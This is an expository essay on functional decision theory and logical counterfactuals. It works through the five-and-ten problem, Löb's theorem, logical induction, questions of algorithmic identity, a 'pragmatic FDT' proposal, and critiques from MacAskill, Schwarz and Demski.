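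### Proof search and the five-and-ten problem

Soares and Fallenstein's second attempt treats the environment as a program whose output is the agent's payoff, and doesn't need a graph. The agent searches for proofs of statements of the form "if my algorithm returns this policy, the environment returns that outcome". It starts with the best outcome, works down, and adopts the first policy for which it finds a proof. If the environment contains copies of the agent, a proof can account for them without anyone having to locate them first.

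One test case for this approach is retrocausal blackmail, in which a researcher with a copy of an AI system's code may release a virus and demand payment. The system first looks for a policy that provably loses nothing. It rejects paying, because the researcher would foresee the payment and release the virus. It chooses to refuse, because the researcher would foresee the refusal and do nothing.

This defines a good choice but is not a practical program, since no computer can determine in general whether a proof exists. The search also handles chance poorly, because the agent needs a proof that a policy leads to a particular outcome. A more basic problem is that an agent who searches for proofs treats "if" as the ordinary logical conditional, which is true whenever its first half is false.

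Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, show what can go wrong in about the easiest decision there is. An agent may take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible. Let A be the agent's output and U its payoff. The agent spends a long time looking for proofs of statements of this form:

(A = 5 → U = *x*) and (A = 10 → U = *y*)

The arrow means "if … then", and *x* and *y* can each be 0, 5 or 10. If the agent finds a proof in which *x* is greater than *y*, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. The environment pays out whichever bill the agent takes. If the agent searches for long enough, it always takes the $5, a failure that is hard to foresee.

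The argument uses Löb's theorem, which also explains why two FairBots cooperate. Let P be the statement "if A = 5, then U = 5, and if A = 10, then U = 0".

1. Suppose P has a proof. Given enough time, the agent will find it. Since 5 is greater than 0, the agent takes the $5.
2. The payoff is then 5, so the first half of P is true.
3. The agent doesn't take the $10. The conditional "if A = 10, then U = 0" therefore has a false "if" clause, which makes the second half of P true.
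4. So if P has a proof, P is true. This follows from the code of the two programs, and the agent's formal system can prove it. By Löb's theorem, P has a proof.
5. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

The agent turns down the $10 because it has proved a conditional that is true only because it turns down the $10. Demski and Garrabrant call this a *spurious proof*. The agent makes no logical mistake and believes nothing false. More time to think won't help, and because the agent never takes the $10, it never finds out what would have happened if it had.

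Starting with the best outcome, as Soares and Fallenstein do, avoids the trap. The agent first looks for an action that provably pays $10, and it can prove from the environment's code that taking the $10 does. It cannot first find a spurious proof that taking the $5 pays $10, because if it did, it would take the $5 and receive only $5, and its formal system would have proved something false.

*Modal updateless decision theory* turns this idea into a precise model by describing the agent and its environment in modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility, with "necessary" read as "provable". In a comment on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the researcher Abram Demski cites this model as a sign that the idea of logical counterfactuals has some merit. The agent takes only one action, but what it can prove gives it a well-defined set of possibilities to compare.

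The guarantee holds only when the agent is reasoning about itself. Soares and Fallenstein imagine using the same search to advise a program that always returns "low", where "high" would earn 3, "medium" 2 and "low" 1. Because the program provably never returns "medium", one can prove that if it did, it would earn 3. The search may therefore recommend "medium", depending on its order. They ask what it would mean for this program to choose "high", and whether a rock with "low" written on it counts as an agent.

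Another repair is the "chicken rule", which a commenter on *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* calls the standard solution. If the agent proves which action it will take, it takes a different one. As long as its formal system is sound, it will never find such a proof, so it can't reject the $10 on that basis. But the same commenter notes that the Troll Bridge problem defeats the rule. In this problem, a troll will blow up a bridge if the agent crosses it only because the chicken rule was triggered. Suppose the agent could prove that crossing leads to an explosion. It would then cross only if the chicken rule made it do so, and the troll would blow up the bridge. So if "crossing leads to an explosion" is provable, it is true. The agent can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove that crossing leads to an explosion. It therefore never crosses, even though the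 troll would leave the bridge intact if the agent crossed for ordinary reasons.

### Agents who can predict the predictor

Soares and Fallenstein describe a game in which being good at prediction is a disadvantage. Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets their number in dollars. Otherwise, both get nothing. One player is a human, and the other is a UDT agent that can simulate her perfectly. The human has heard that the agent is a powerful predictor, so she writes 9 and trusts it to foresee this. The agent does, and writes 1.

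The same thing can happen in Newcomb's problem, where it is called *Agent Simulates Predictor*. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* analyzes two versions. In both, the predictor reads the agent's code, searches for a proof of what the agent will do, and fills box B only if it proves that the agent will take one box. The agent looks for a proof that some act pays $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then nothing, and performs the first act for which it finds one.

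The versions differ only in which side uses which formal system. One side uses Peano arithmetic and can search through proofs of any length. The other uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, but only considers proofs up to some large fixed length. ZFC is stronger and can prove that Peano arithmetic is sound.

| | Agent uses ZFC, predictor uses Peano arithmetic | Agent uses Peano arithmetic, predictor uses ZFC |
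|---|---|---|
| Agent's choice | One box | Two boxes |
| Box B | Full | Empty |
| Payoff | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

In the first version, the agent's search is finite, so a proof in Peano arithmetic can trace each step and establish how it ends. The agent's reasoning includes this fact and the assumption that whatever Peano arithmetic proves is true, so it can prove that it takes one box exactly when the predictor proves that it does. It finds no way to get $1,001,000, but it finds a proof that taking one box pays $1,000,000.

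In the second version, the predictor's search is finite, and the agent can trace it to work out whether box B is full. If B is full, the agent can prove that taking both boxes pays $1,001,000. If B is empty, it can prove that taking both pays $1,000 and can't prove that anything pays more. It takes both boxes in either case. The predictor can prove this too, so it leaves B empty.

A commenter on the post suggests that the second agent may be right to take both boxes, because its formal system can't prove that the predictor's is consistent. But the commenter still worries that this agent can prove that taking only one box would pay $0 and can't prove that it would pay $1,000,000.

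Both predictors work from the agent's code, both are always right, and the boxes hold the same prizes, yet the same kind of agent earns a thousand times as much in one situation as in the other. An engineer who sorted predictors only into code-based and trait-based would miss this difference, so she would also have to record how the agent's reasoning compares with the predictor's.

### Betting on logical facts

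For decisions that involve chance or unsettled mathematics, an agent needs probabilities as well as proofs. A *logical inductor* is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before it can prove or refute them. It works like a market where simple programs trade bets on these statements, and the prices serve as probabilities. An agent could evaluate an action by checking the price of a bet on the action's payoff, where the bet is called off if the agent doesn't take that action.

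However, *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* explains how the five-and-ten problem comes back. Suppose a single trader starts with most of the money in the market. It bets correctly on what happens if the agent takes the $5, and it bets that taking the $10 would pay very little. The agent follows the prices and takes the $5. The bets about the $10 are then cancelled, so the trader loses nothing and can do the same in the next round.

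One remedy is to make the agent try every action at random now and then. The trader's bets about the $10 then sometimes count, the trader loses money, and the agent learns to take the $10 nearly all the time. But random trials can be disastrous if an action is dangerous. They can also mislead the agent when its payoff depends on a prediction. Suppose the agent gets a further $100 if a predictor, who knows no more than the agent, expects it to take the $5. The predictor can't tell when a random trial is coming, so its forecast is the same whichever bill the agent takes in the trial. The agent therefore learns that taking the $10 is always better by $5. It ends up with about $10 a round, while an agent that reliably took the $5 would get $105.

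A second obstacle remains even if the predictor can foresee the random trials. Suppose the agent knows whether a certain bit is 0 or 1, and the predictor doesn't. If the bit is 1, the agent gets an extra $100 provided the predictor expects it to take the $5 whenever the bit is 0. The best policy to choose before learning the bit is to take the $10 on a 1 and the $5 on a 0, which pays an average of $57.50. But an agent that already knows the bit is 0 has nothing to gain from the prediction, and an agent that knows the bit is 1 can't affect what it would have done on a 0. The agent therefore takes the $10 every time and gets $10. An agent following UDT would choose a policy using its original probabilities, but a logical inductor has no such prior to return to.

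Logical induction provides conditionals, but not the ones FDT needs. Demski describes them as closer in spirit to EDT. They therefore bring back EDT's problem with the smoking lesion.

Other formal approaches may do better. In a podcast interview (AXRP, 2021), the researcher Vanessa Kosoy says that infra-Bayesianism basically solves Newcomb's problem, counterfactual mugging and the other puzzles that UDT was invented for. An infra-Bayesian agent can represent its uncertainty with a set of probability distributions and plan for the worst of them. A working theory of this kind would support Yudkowsky and Soares's description of the problem as technical. But even if a method gives the answers its inventors wanted in all the familiar puzzles, that doesn't show there was a fact about those puzzles to discover.

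### Whether there is a fact to find

Schwarz doubts that there is any good model for supposing impossible propositions. Besides the principle of explosion, he worries about probability. An agent who supposes that her procedure returns "two boxes" presumably remains certain of elementary arithmetic, which entails that it returns "one box". She is then certain of some axioms while denying something that follows from them, and no ordinary probability function allows this. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that a theorem that justifies maximising expected utility under CDT also applies to FDT, but according to Schwarz the theorem assumes that the agent's probabilities stay coherent.

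He also asks what else changes along with the output. Suppose FDT recommends act A in one problem and act B in another. When the agent imagines FDT recommending a different act in the first problem, does its recommendation in the second stay the same? If it doesn't, she may choose an act because of the benefits of some other act in a problem she isn't facing.

MacAskill tries to imagine the closest world in which 6288 + 1048 isn't 7336, and arrives at one with no atoms or electrons, because the laws of nature depend on mathematics. He calls FDT a "promissory note" until somebody explains which world to imagine. The essay against FDT denies that there is anything to explain. Its author can't see what could settle whether, if one mathematical function had a different output, another, similar function would too, as in the case of two brothers or two successive versions of the same language model.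 Since few predictors simulate a person exactly, the author concludes that FDT doesn't give an answer even in Newcomb's problem.

Demski accepts that the difficulty is grave and says it would seem damning if some other theory could avoid it, but he doesn't think any can. CDT also needs someone to supply a causal graph, and learning that graph may be harder than it looks. A robot that plays repeatedly against an exact simulation of itself would probably learn more easily that it controls the simulation than that the two are causally independent.

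Demski also made a bolder argument, that physics is mathematics and so causal counterfactuals must ultimately be logical ones. Another commenter replied that a physical system has well-defined counterfactuals, since one can ask how it would develop if someone suddenly changed its state. Demski then withdrew the argument. The withdrawal is significant because, without the argument, CDT's problem is similar to FDT's but not the same. Experimenters can change a cause and watch what happens, but nobody can change what a function returns for a given input.

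Demski also suggests that logical counterfactuals may be subjective. Many Bayesians think probabilities describe an agent's beliefs rather than a fact about the world, and an agent's views about impossible suppositions could be subjective in the same way. This fits Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison of the scenarios Fiona imagines to notes on scratch paper. Demski adds that it is still better to leave fewer things undetermined.

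The comparison with probability is helpful but incomplete. If a forecaster says "70% chance of rain" on a hundred days, we can count how many had rain. Nobody can check Fiona's opinion about what would have followed from an output that her procedure never gives, just as nobody in the market ever had to settle the bets on the untaken $10. Soares was once less sure that the problem was technical. In 2014 he and Fallenstein asked which laws of logic would fail if an algorithm returned something other than what it returns, and wrote that it was "not clear that these questions are meaningful".

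### Imagining different code

In *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*, Jessica Taylor proposes two ways to manage without them. The first, *counterfactual nonrealism*, accepts that there is no fact about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. While the agent is still deciding, it doesn't know what it will do, so it can ask what each action would imply given what it knows so far. Those implications become trivial once it knows its choice. Taylor notes that spurious proofs are still a danger, and that it becomes hard for one agent to judge another's choice, because an agent with more computing power may already know what the other will do.

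The second alternative, which Taylor prefers, is *policy-dependent source code*. Suppose a robot learns that its code is "A" and goes left. If it had gone right, it would have found that it was running some other program, "B". This scenario is consistent, since in it the programmers wrote something else. The robot can therefore consider what would happen if it went right, even with a proof that "A" goes left, so the chicken rule becomes unnecessary. Schwarz makes a similar suggestion when he asks why FDT doesn't have the agent suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A", an ordinary claim that could be true.

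Demski objects that the consistent scenarios may be very strange. Suppose the robot has learned over many rounds that going left yields a reward of 10 and going right yields 5. A world where a robot had learned this and still went right might be one where such rounds are rare and going right is likely to yield 100. If the robot treats that world as a real possibility, it will go right. Demski imagines programs with built-in exceptions, such as "go right if you have done so in less than a tenth of your turns so far". If even one such program runs in a world with unusually high rewards, the robot may continue to go right occasionally just to resemble that program.

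Taylor replies that logical counterfactuals are even stranger, because they require the robot to imagine that a program designed to maximise its reward calculates correctly yet picks the smaller reward. She finds it more natural to conclude that a robot that goes right isn't a maximiser. She also concedes that her approach will have a lot in common with EDT, and compares Demski's case to the smoking lesion. Demski comes to find the idea more plausible but still expects his objection to apply.

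A robot could avoid the strange worlds by imagining the smallest possible change to its code and keeping everything else as it is. This works well in Newcomb's problem, because a predictor who reads different code makes a different prediction. But against a twin with the same code, the robot has to decide whether the change affects the twin's code too. The robot will defect if the change leaves out the twin, but it needs a reason to include the twin, since they are two separate machines.

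### Filling in the payoff table

An engineer who builds and tests programs can avoid most of this. She can write one program that takes one box and another that takes both, let a predictor read each, and record what they earn. She never has to suppose the impossible, that a program returns something other than what it does return. What would happen if she installed the second program instead of the first is an ordinary question about cause and effect. The fourth premise therefore looks safe on this point for programs that somebody has written.

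FDT isn't yet a program the engineer can test. She first has to give it a rule for working out what follows from outputs it won't return, and how much it earns depends on the rule. Fiona, who uses FDT with a hand-drawn graph, expects $990,000 from Newcomb's problem. An agent that relies on proofs gets $1,000,000 or $1,000, depending on which formal systems it and the predictor use. An agent that uses logical induction with random trials misses the $100 bonus every time. The engineer can test all of these and keep whichever earns the most, but her table will show results for each rule rather than for FDT in general.

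An agent deciding what its own procedure should return has a harder problem. It will produce only one output, so it will observe only one of the payoffs it is trying to compare. It could consult the engineer's records, which show that programs that took one box usually found a million. But to use them, it has to assume that if it took both boxes, it would do as badly as the programs that did. A two-boxer will object that this confuses a sign with an effect, and that medical records in the smoking lesion problem would show just as clearly that smokers die young. The agent still has to decide which of these correlations would hold if it chose differently, and it can't learn that from the records.

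## When two processes run the same algorithm

An engineer who counts code-based predictors has to distinguish them from other predictors. A predictor that runs an exact copy of the agent's program is easy to classify. But a predictor might run a simplified model of the agent, or a program that usually agrees with the agent for reasons nobody has looked into. MacAskill argues in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that there is no fact about whether such a process is running the agent's algorithm. If he is right, there is no correct count, and it is often unclear what FDT recommends.

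### Two calculators with opposite signs

MacAskill imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one wouldn't. For 6288 + 1048 the foreign calculator displays −7336, and for 3 − 8 it displays 5. If the minus sign means the same thing abroad, the foreign calculator works out the answer and then reverses its sign, which is a different algorithm. If people there put the minus sign in front of positive numbers and leave it off negative ones, the two calculators run the same algorithm in different notations. MacAskill thinks that there are only two physical processes here, and that which algorithm each one runs depends on how someone interprets the display.

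He says the same about a predictor who simulates the agent. FDT recommends taking one box if the simulation is interpreted as running the agent's algorithm, and taking both if it isn't.

The interpretation seems to matter less than this suggests. Suppose a predictor's simulation of Fiona, who follows FDT, is 99% accurate but prints "two" when it finds that Fiona would take one box, and "one" when it finds that she would take both. If the predictor knows about the reversal, the predictor fills box B after reading "two", and Fiona should take one box. If the predictor takes the printout literally, the predictor fills box B after reading "one", so Fiona should take both boxes and expect $991,000. What Fiona should do depends on how the printout affects the money, which is a physical fact, and not on what the word "two" means.

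A commenter on *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* describes a prisoner's dilemma between twins, a sister in a red room and a brother in a blue one. Their programs are the same, except that his is in a language where capital and small letters have swapped roles. The sister supposes that her procedure cooperates in the red room. If the procedure treats the two colours alike, she can swap "red" and "blue" throughout the record of that calculation and get another valid calculation, so the procedure also cooperates in a blue room. Translating a program between the two languages never changes what it does, so her brother cooperates too. By the same steps, if she defects, he defects. She cooperates because they both do better when both cooperate than when both defect.

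MacAskill's other argument is harder to answer. On most accounts of computation, a physical process runs an algorithm if some mapping matches the states of the process to the steps of the algorithm, and there are usually many such mappings. Part of the US economy might therefore match FDT's algorithm. If it did, an agent who imagined her procedure returning a different output would also have to imagine a different economy, and that difference could easily matter more to her decision than the contents of the two boxes.

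Some of these mappings are very easy to make. Suppose someone records a share price every second while Fiona deliberates, and no price occurs twice. A table could pair each price with the step her calculation had reached at that moment, and under this mapping, the share price carried out her procedure. But nobody could write the table without a record of her calculation, and the table doesn't cover what the price would have done if she had faced different boxes. Requiring a mapping to work for other inputs would rule out this one, though several others might remain.

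Demski agrees that this is one of the main obstacles, and that a satisfactory account shouldn't have each process running very many algorithms at once. But he accepts that FDT needs a fact about which algorithm a process runs, because he thinks he already needs such facts to explain suffering. In his view, whether an organism is suffering depends on what computations are occurring in it, whatever it is made of. This argument will persuade only readers who share his view of the mind, and it gives them a reason to look for an account of which algorithm a process runs but doesn't provide that account.

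### Scots, and a lesion that becomes a predictor

The predictor who knows only whether an agent is Scottish or English seems clearly trait-based, but Demski isn't sure. Suppose that 10% of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children, that this is partly why they take two boxes, and that the agent is one of them. If her procedure had returned "one box", theirs might have too. If 60% of Scots take one box, the figure would then have been 70%, and a predictor who goes by the majority would have made the same forecast. But if 45% do, the figure would have been 55%, and the predictor would have filled her box.

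If the agent's choice makes no such difference, Demski is content for FDT to recommend taking both boxes. FDT treats the transparent-box case as a Newcomb problem and EDT doesn't, so he expects other cases to be Newcomb problems for EDT but not for FDT.

MacAskill also objects that FDT's advice changes too suddenly. He imagines a lesion that inclines people to take one box and also causes money to appear in box B through a purely physical process. FDT recommends taking both boxes. If instead an agent examines the lesion, sees that it will make its owner take one box, and puts the money in, MacAskill presumes that a follower of FDT will want to take one box, because someone is now making a prediction. He asks why the agent's involvement should matter so much, and what happens if the agent only partly understands what it is doing. One could also make the lesion itself more complicated, step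 by step, until it works like a predictor. At some step a tiny physical change would flip FDT's advice, which he finds very implausible.

A defender of FDT could deny that the other agent makes any difference, because that agent is still only reading a lesion. But this doesn't address the case of the lesion that gradually becomes a predictor. Demski replies that every theory based on expected utility has sudden changes like this. If one act is worth 0.999 and another is worth 1, a small adjustment can reverse the recommendation. A slight change in a coin's bias can also reverse CDT's advice if the coin determines which of two causal structures the agent is in.

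In Demski's examples, though, the two acts are almost equally good at the point where the advice changes. With the lesion, if dependence is all or nothing, one tiny change turns the usual $1,000 loss from taking one box into the usual $979,000 gain. An agent who is unsure can avoid this jump, because the advantage of taking one box rises smoothly with her probability that the forecast depends on her procedure. But an agent who knew every physical detail of the lesion could be unsure only about whether the lesion counts as running her algorithm, and MacAskill thinks that question has no answer.

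### Pragmatic FDT

Pragmatic FDT, the 2026 proposal in which the agent departs from CDT only when a search finds something better, doesn't try to define when two algorithms are the same. Instead, the agent looks for a mapping between her own procedure and some process in the world. Let *f* be her procedure and *h* the process, each of which turns inputs into outputs. A mapping φ relabels the inputs and outputs of *f* as inputs and outputs of *h*, in a way that can be reversed. The mapping holds if, for every input *x* that it covers:

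*h*(φ(*x*)) = φ(*f*(*x*))

Relabelling the input and running *h* gives the same result as running *f* and relabelling the output. For the two calculators, the mapping leaves the sums unchanged and reverses the sign of each answer. This mapping works for every sum, so the agent doesn't need to know what the foreign minus sign means.

A mapping can also cover just the inputs that matter. Two negotiators from the same culture might match only in how they respond to a low offer. In terms of mappings, the agent's four steps are:

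1. She takes CDT's recommendation as her default.
2. She searches for mappings that probably hold. Exact copies and faithful simulations are the easiest to recognise. If she can't see inside a process, she can give it many inputs and try to find one where it diverges from her own procedure.
3. For each mapping, she finds the rule that would do best if adopting it also made the other process follow the relabelled version of that rule. She weights the result by her probability that the mapping holds. If it doesn't hold, she assumes that the world behaves as CDT says.
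4. She adopts the best rule she has found if it beats the default.

The fourth step needs care. Suppose she faces a 99% accurate simulator, already expects to take one box, and is therefore 99% sure that box B is full. Under CDT, taking both boxes is then worth $991,000 and taking one is worth $990,000, so she would keep the default and take both. To avoid this, she has to evaluate the default under the same mapping, supposing that the simulation also returned "two boxes". Taking both is then worth $11,000, so she takes one box.

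The proposal gives different advice for different predictors:

| Predictor | Advice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reads a gene that matches people's choices 99.9% of the time | Both boxes | She has no evidence that the gene would change with her decision |
| Goes by nationality | Both boxes | Her procedure doesn't determine her nationality |
| Has a shrewd person's instinct for who will take one box | Usually both boxes | The instinct responds to her decision process, but only to a limited extent |
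| Simulates her | One box | The simulation returns what she returns |
| Simulates her, but she can tell when she is in the simulation | One box in the simulation, both outside it | She gets $1,001,000 |

The advice changes twice as the predictors become more expert and the agent becomes sharper. On this view the changes aren't a flaw, because each happens where a profitable mapping appears or where the most profitable way to use it changes. The agent weights each mapping by its probability, so her advantage also rises gradually as she becomes more confident in it.

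The advice about the shrewd person is doubtful, however. If the person is right 60% of the time because the predictions depend on how the agent deliberates, taking one box earns $199,000 more on average. Even if there is only a 1% chance that the instinct works this way, and the person otherwise goes by the agent's looks, taking one box still earns more. With a million dollars in box B, the proposal's own third step usually favours taking one box.

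The gene is an even more accurate predictor than the simulator. A follower of EDT expects $999,000 from taking one box and $2,000 from taking both. A follower of pragmatic FDT ignores the gene because no mapping she can test connects the gene to her decision.

### A copy that agrees 90% of the time

Most of the processes an agent might resemble are only partly similar to her. A commenter on *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* says FDT has two unsolved problems, logical counterfactuals and how to handle this partial similarity. Without a way to measure similarity between algorithms, the commenter argues, FDT can be relied on to cooperate only with exact copies of its own source code. The commenter would like a measure that applies to one decision at a time, since two agents could be similar enough for some decisions but not for others.

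Pragmatic FDT offers a partial answer. Suppose an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against a program that has made the same choice as her in 90 out of 100 tests. The payoffs are the same as in the program games: 3 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, and 5 and 0 if only one defects. Let *p* be her probability that the mapping holds for this decision, and *r* the probability that the other program cooperates if it doesn't hold. Her options are worth:

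Cooperate: *p* × 3 + (1 − *p*) × 3*r*

Defect: *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (1 + 4*r*)

If *p* is 90%, cooperating is better by at least 1.6, whatever *r* is. But the tests don't show that *p* is 90%. Perhaps 80 of them had an obvious answer that any sensible program would give, and the two programs agreed on all of those but on only half of the 20 difficult ones, as often as two coin flips would. If the prisoner's dilemma is like the difficult tests, the agent has little reason to think the mapping holds here, and she should probably defect. She therefore needs to know how often the two programs agree on decisions like this one, and why, because shared habits could make them match perfectly even if neither would change its choice when the other did.

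*Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* describes a prisoner's dilemma in which your own choice seems to determine whether you and the other player run the same algorithm. The other player is psychologically identical to you up to the moment of the dilemma, and then defects. Under FDT, it seems you should defect too, since cooperating would give you the worst payoff. But if you defect, you were running the same algorithm after all, so you should have cooperated. And if you cooperate, your algorithms are different, so you should have defected.

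In the puzzle, whether the algorithms are the same depends on the final choice. If both procedures are deterministic and start from the same state with the same inputs, they must return the same choice. If chance plays a part, the two players share a probability *c* of cooperating. With independent chance events and the payoffs above, each player's expected payoff is 3*c* + 1 − *c*², which rises from 1 when *c* is 0 to 3 when *c* is 1. A follower of FDT who doesn't know the other's move would therefore make *c* as high as she can. Once she knows that the other player has defected, she is in the same position as an agent who can see into box B.

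### An algorithm that reads a gene

The same essay considers ways to define dependence without asking about impossible outputs. The agent could ask how much she would expect to win if she *learned* that her procedure returns "one box". But learning this would also give her evidence about her genes, so she would take one box against the gene-based predictor, which FDT isn't supposed to recommend. She could instead count only what the news would tell her about other algorithms. The essay's counterexample is a new version of the smoking lesion, in which the lesion itself is harmless, but an algorithm checks whether each person has it and, if so, damages their health and makes them more likely to smoke. This algorithm's output correlates with that of the agent's procedure, so she would give up smoking for no benefit.

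A follower of pragmatic FDT can keep smoking. The algorithm takes the state of her body as its input, not her decision procedure. Even if its outputs correlate with people's choices across a population, she has no evidence that the outputs would change if her procedure did.

The essay's hardest case compares a predictor who reads a gene with one who runs a simulation that is wrong in exactly the same cases as the gene. According to the essay, FDT recommends taking both boxes against the gene reader and one box against the simulator. A commenter replies that FDT recommends taking both boxes against either predictor. If the simulation's errors always coincide with the gene's, FDT's recommendation has no influence on the simulated choice.

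The commenter is right if the two predictors' errors would still coincide after a change to the agent's procedure. But if the errors just happen to have coincided for everyone tested so far, the simulation might respond to such a change when the gene wouldn't, and then taking one box is better. The best choice can therefore differ between two predictors with identical records.

### What it means for a mapping to hold

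jessicata (2026), in *A cat-belling problem for FDT*, argues that logical counterfactuals about what programs return don't exist, and that FDT is ill-defined because it needs them. Pragmatic FDT seems to escape this objection, since "the mapping holds" is an ordinary claim about what two processes return. The agent can test it without supposing anything impossible.

However, in the third step she also assumes that the other process's output would change if hers did, and the equation doesn't guarantee this. Suppose a program prints "one box" whatever its input, and Fiona's procedure returns "one box" for every version of Newcomb's problem with at least $10,000 in box B. The two match on all those inputs, but if Fiona's procedure had returned "two boxes", the program would still have printed "one box". She can tell them apart by trying a version with a smaller prize, where she would take both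 boxes and the program would still print "one box". But she still has to infer, from how a process responds to other inputs, what it would have returned if she had chosen differently on this one.

Pragmatic FDT fixes in advance which mapping the agent uses and how she uses it, so that she never reasons far enough from a false supposition to reach a contradiction. This is a sensible precaution for a working program, but it can still fail, for example against a predictor who rewards the agent for choosing her second-best option. It also doesn't explain why she should count as controlling a match with a simulation but not a match with a gene.

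An engineer can make that distinction by experiment. She edits a copy of the agent so that it takes both boxes, changes nothing else, and checks whether the predictor's forecast changes. It usually will if the predictor simulates the agent, but not if it reads the agent's genes. She can repeat the test at every stage of MacAskill's series from lesion to predictor and record how often the edit changes the forecast. She will probably get a range of percentages, which she can use in her formula without deciding at which stage the lesion begins to run the agent's algorithm.

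The result depends on when the engineer makes the edit. If a predictor relies on the agent's past behavior, an edit made this morning won't change the forecast, but one made before the agent's first decision might. The engineer should therefore consider this predictor when designing a new agent, even though an agent deciding today can't change its own past behavior. Late edits also leave a simulator's copy or a twin unchanged, and a follower of CDT will say that an agent's choice is like a late edit. Under pragmatic FDT, the agent reasons as if the edit had changed the simulation and the twin too, and testing the mapping won't show the engineer whether it should.

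## The standard by which procedures are compared

Whether an edit to an agent's code changes a forecast depends on when the predictor read the code. This causes trouble for the second premise of the frequency reduction, which ranks procedures by how much utility their users obtain. "This procedure earns the most" can mean at least three things:

- Adopting the procedure would cause the highest expected payoff.
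- Learning that one has the procedure would be the best news, given everything one already knows.
- The procedure has the highest expected payoff from the prior, meaning the probabilities that held before any prediction or observation in the problem.

### One predictor last week and another tomorrow

Suppose a follower of CDT can replace its own code today. Last week a predictor read the code, worked out what the agent or any successor it installed would do, and filled or didn't fill a box B. Tomorrow a second predictor will read whatever code is running by then and prepare another pair of boxes. Both predictors are 99% accurate, and both offer the usual prizes. The agent can install any of four successors:

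| Last week's predictor | Tomorrow's predictor | Caused by installing it | Expected on learning one has it | Expected from the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box | One box | $1,000,000 | $1,980,000 | $1,980,000 |
| Two boxes | One box | $1,001,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,001,000 |
| One box | Two boxes | $21,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Two boxes | Two boxes | $22,000 | $22,000 | $22,000 |

The causal figures assume a 1% chance that last week's box is full, because the agent expects the predictor to have foreseen a successor that takes both boxes. A different chance would change all four figures by the same amount.

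The agent installs the successor in the second row. Nothing it does today can change last week's forecast, so it sees no reason to give up the extra $1,000. But the new code will cause tomorrow's forecast, so for that forecast it wants a program that takes one box. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a follower of CDT should change itself to stop using CDT in future dilemmas but keep using it in any that are already under way. Under the other two readings, this choice is a mistake, because the successor in the first row earns $979,000 more.

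The frequencies are the same in every column. The agent meets one predictor of each kind, both work from its code, and it knows how accurate they are. Even if it were going to meet ten thousand of tomorrow's predictors for every one of last week's, the columns would still differ on last week's box. With better counts, the agent could work out how much money depends on that difference, but not which column to use.

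The last two columns match only because the agent hasn't yet observed anything that depends on its procedure. They differ for the termite letter. Once the letter has arrived, learning that one has a paying procedure is the better news, since it means losing $100 instead of $10,000. Judged from the prior, paying is worse, with an expected loss of $199 compared with $100 for refusing. Refusing is also better on the causal reading, but that reading and the prior favor different procedures for last week's box. So no two of the three readings always favor the same procedure.

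### Theories that recommend themselves

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest a test that seems to avoid choosing a reading: the correct decision theory should endorse its own use. CDT fails, since its follower has just installed something else. FDT passes, even when its follower Fiona is holding a blackmail letter. She doesn't want to switch to CDT just long enough to pay, because she supposes that a procedure that switched would have attracted more blackmail. In their view, a theory that recommends its own replacement deserves credit for revealing its own flaws but isn't a strong candidate for the correct account of rational choice.

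Not everyone accepts the test. Yudkowsky and Soares report that two causal decision theorists, Simon Burgess and James Joyce, accept that CDT recommends its own replacement but consider this kind of inconsistency over time rational. Oesterheld and Conitzer explain in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* how a causal decision theorist can justify it. CDT's advice changes after the predictor's scan because the agent can no longer affect the prediction. A follower of EDT can hardly object, because EDT's advice about the transparent boxes also changes once the agent has looked into them.

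This is a reasonable defence, and the test is also weaker than it looks. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an "alphabetical decision theory", which tells an agent to pick whichever option comes first in the alphabet. An agent choosing whether to "keep" or "replace" this theory would keep it, because "keep" comes first. Self-endorsement therefore isn't enough to make a theory correct. Fiona's endorsement of FDT also relies on FDT's way of supposing that her procedure is different, which is part of what a two-boxer rejects. CDT's failure is more awkward for its supporters, because CDT fails the test by its own causal reading. But on that reading, CDT is still the right theory to use on last week's box.

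Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that supporters of all three theories would consider it great news that a beloved daughter follows FDT, and that it would be strange to hide textbooks on the correct theory from her. "Great news" fits the second reading. A causal decision theorist can be delighted to hear that his daughter is a one-boxer, since a predictor has probably made her rich. But if the predictor has already studied her, her father might think that converting her to FDT today would cost her $1,000 and gain her nothing.

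### Fair problems

No theory earns the most in every possible problem, because for any theory one can invent a mind reader who rewards people for not following it. Even Fiona would give up FDT if somebody offered a million dollars to everyone who did. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore compare theories only on *fair problems*, in which payoffs depend on what the agent does or would do in the problem, not on how she decides. They also require the agent's beliefs to be accurate. They count Newcomb's problem as fair because the predictor doesn't care why anyone takes one box. They know of no fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival theory.

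Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they can't yet define the class of fair problems precisely. Suppose someone keeps a copy of Fiona, who follows FDT, and punishes anybody who does what the copy does. Fiona always loses, while Carl, who follows CDT, might win. The punishment depends only on how a player acts, not on which theory the player follows, so the game seems fair by the wording of the definition. Intuitively it is unfair to Fiona, and Yudkowsky and Soares would rather compare her result with Carl's result in a game against a copy of Carl. But they have no general way to convert a problem that is unfair to one theory into the matching problem for another, so someone has to decide case by case which of FDT's losses count.

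In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz objects that the class of fair problems favors FDT. The theories disagree about what an outcome "depends on". If dependence means evidence, EDT will often do better than FDT. A causal decision theorist will say that Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the payoff depends partly on the contents of box B, which the agent can't control. Schwarz can vaguely see a reading on which followers of FDT do earn more in many fair problems, but he thinks that reading is tailored to FDT.

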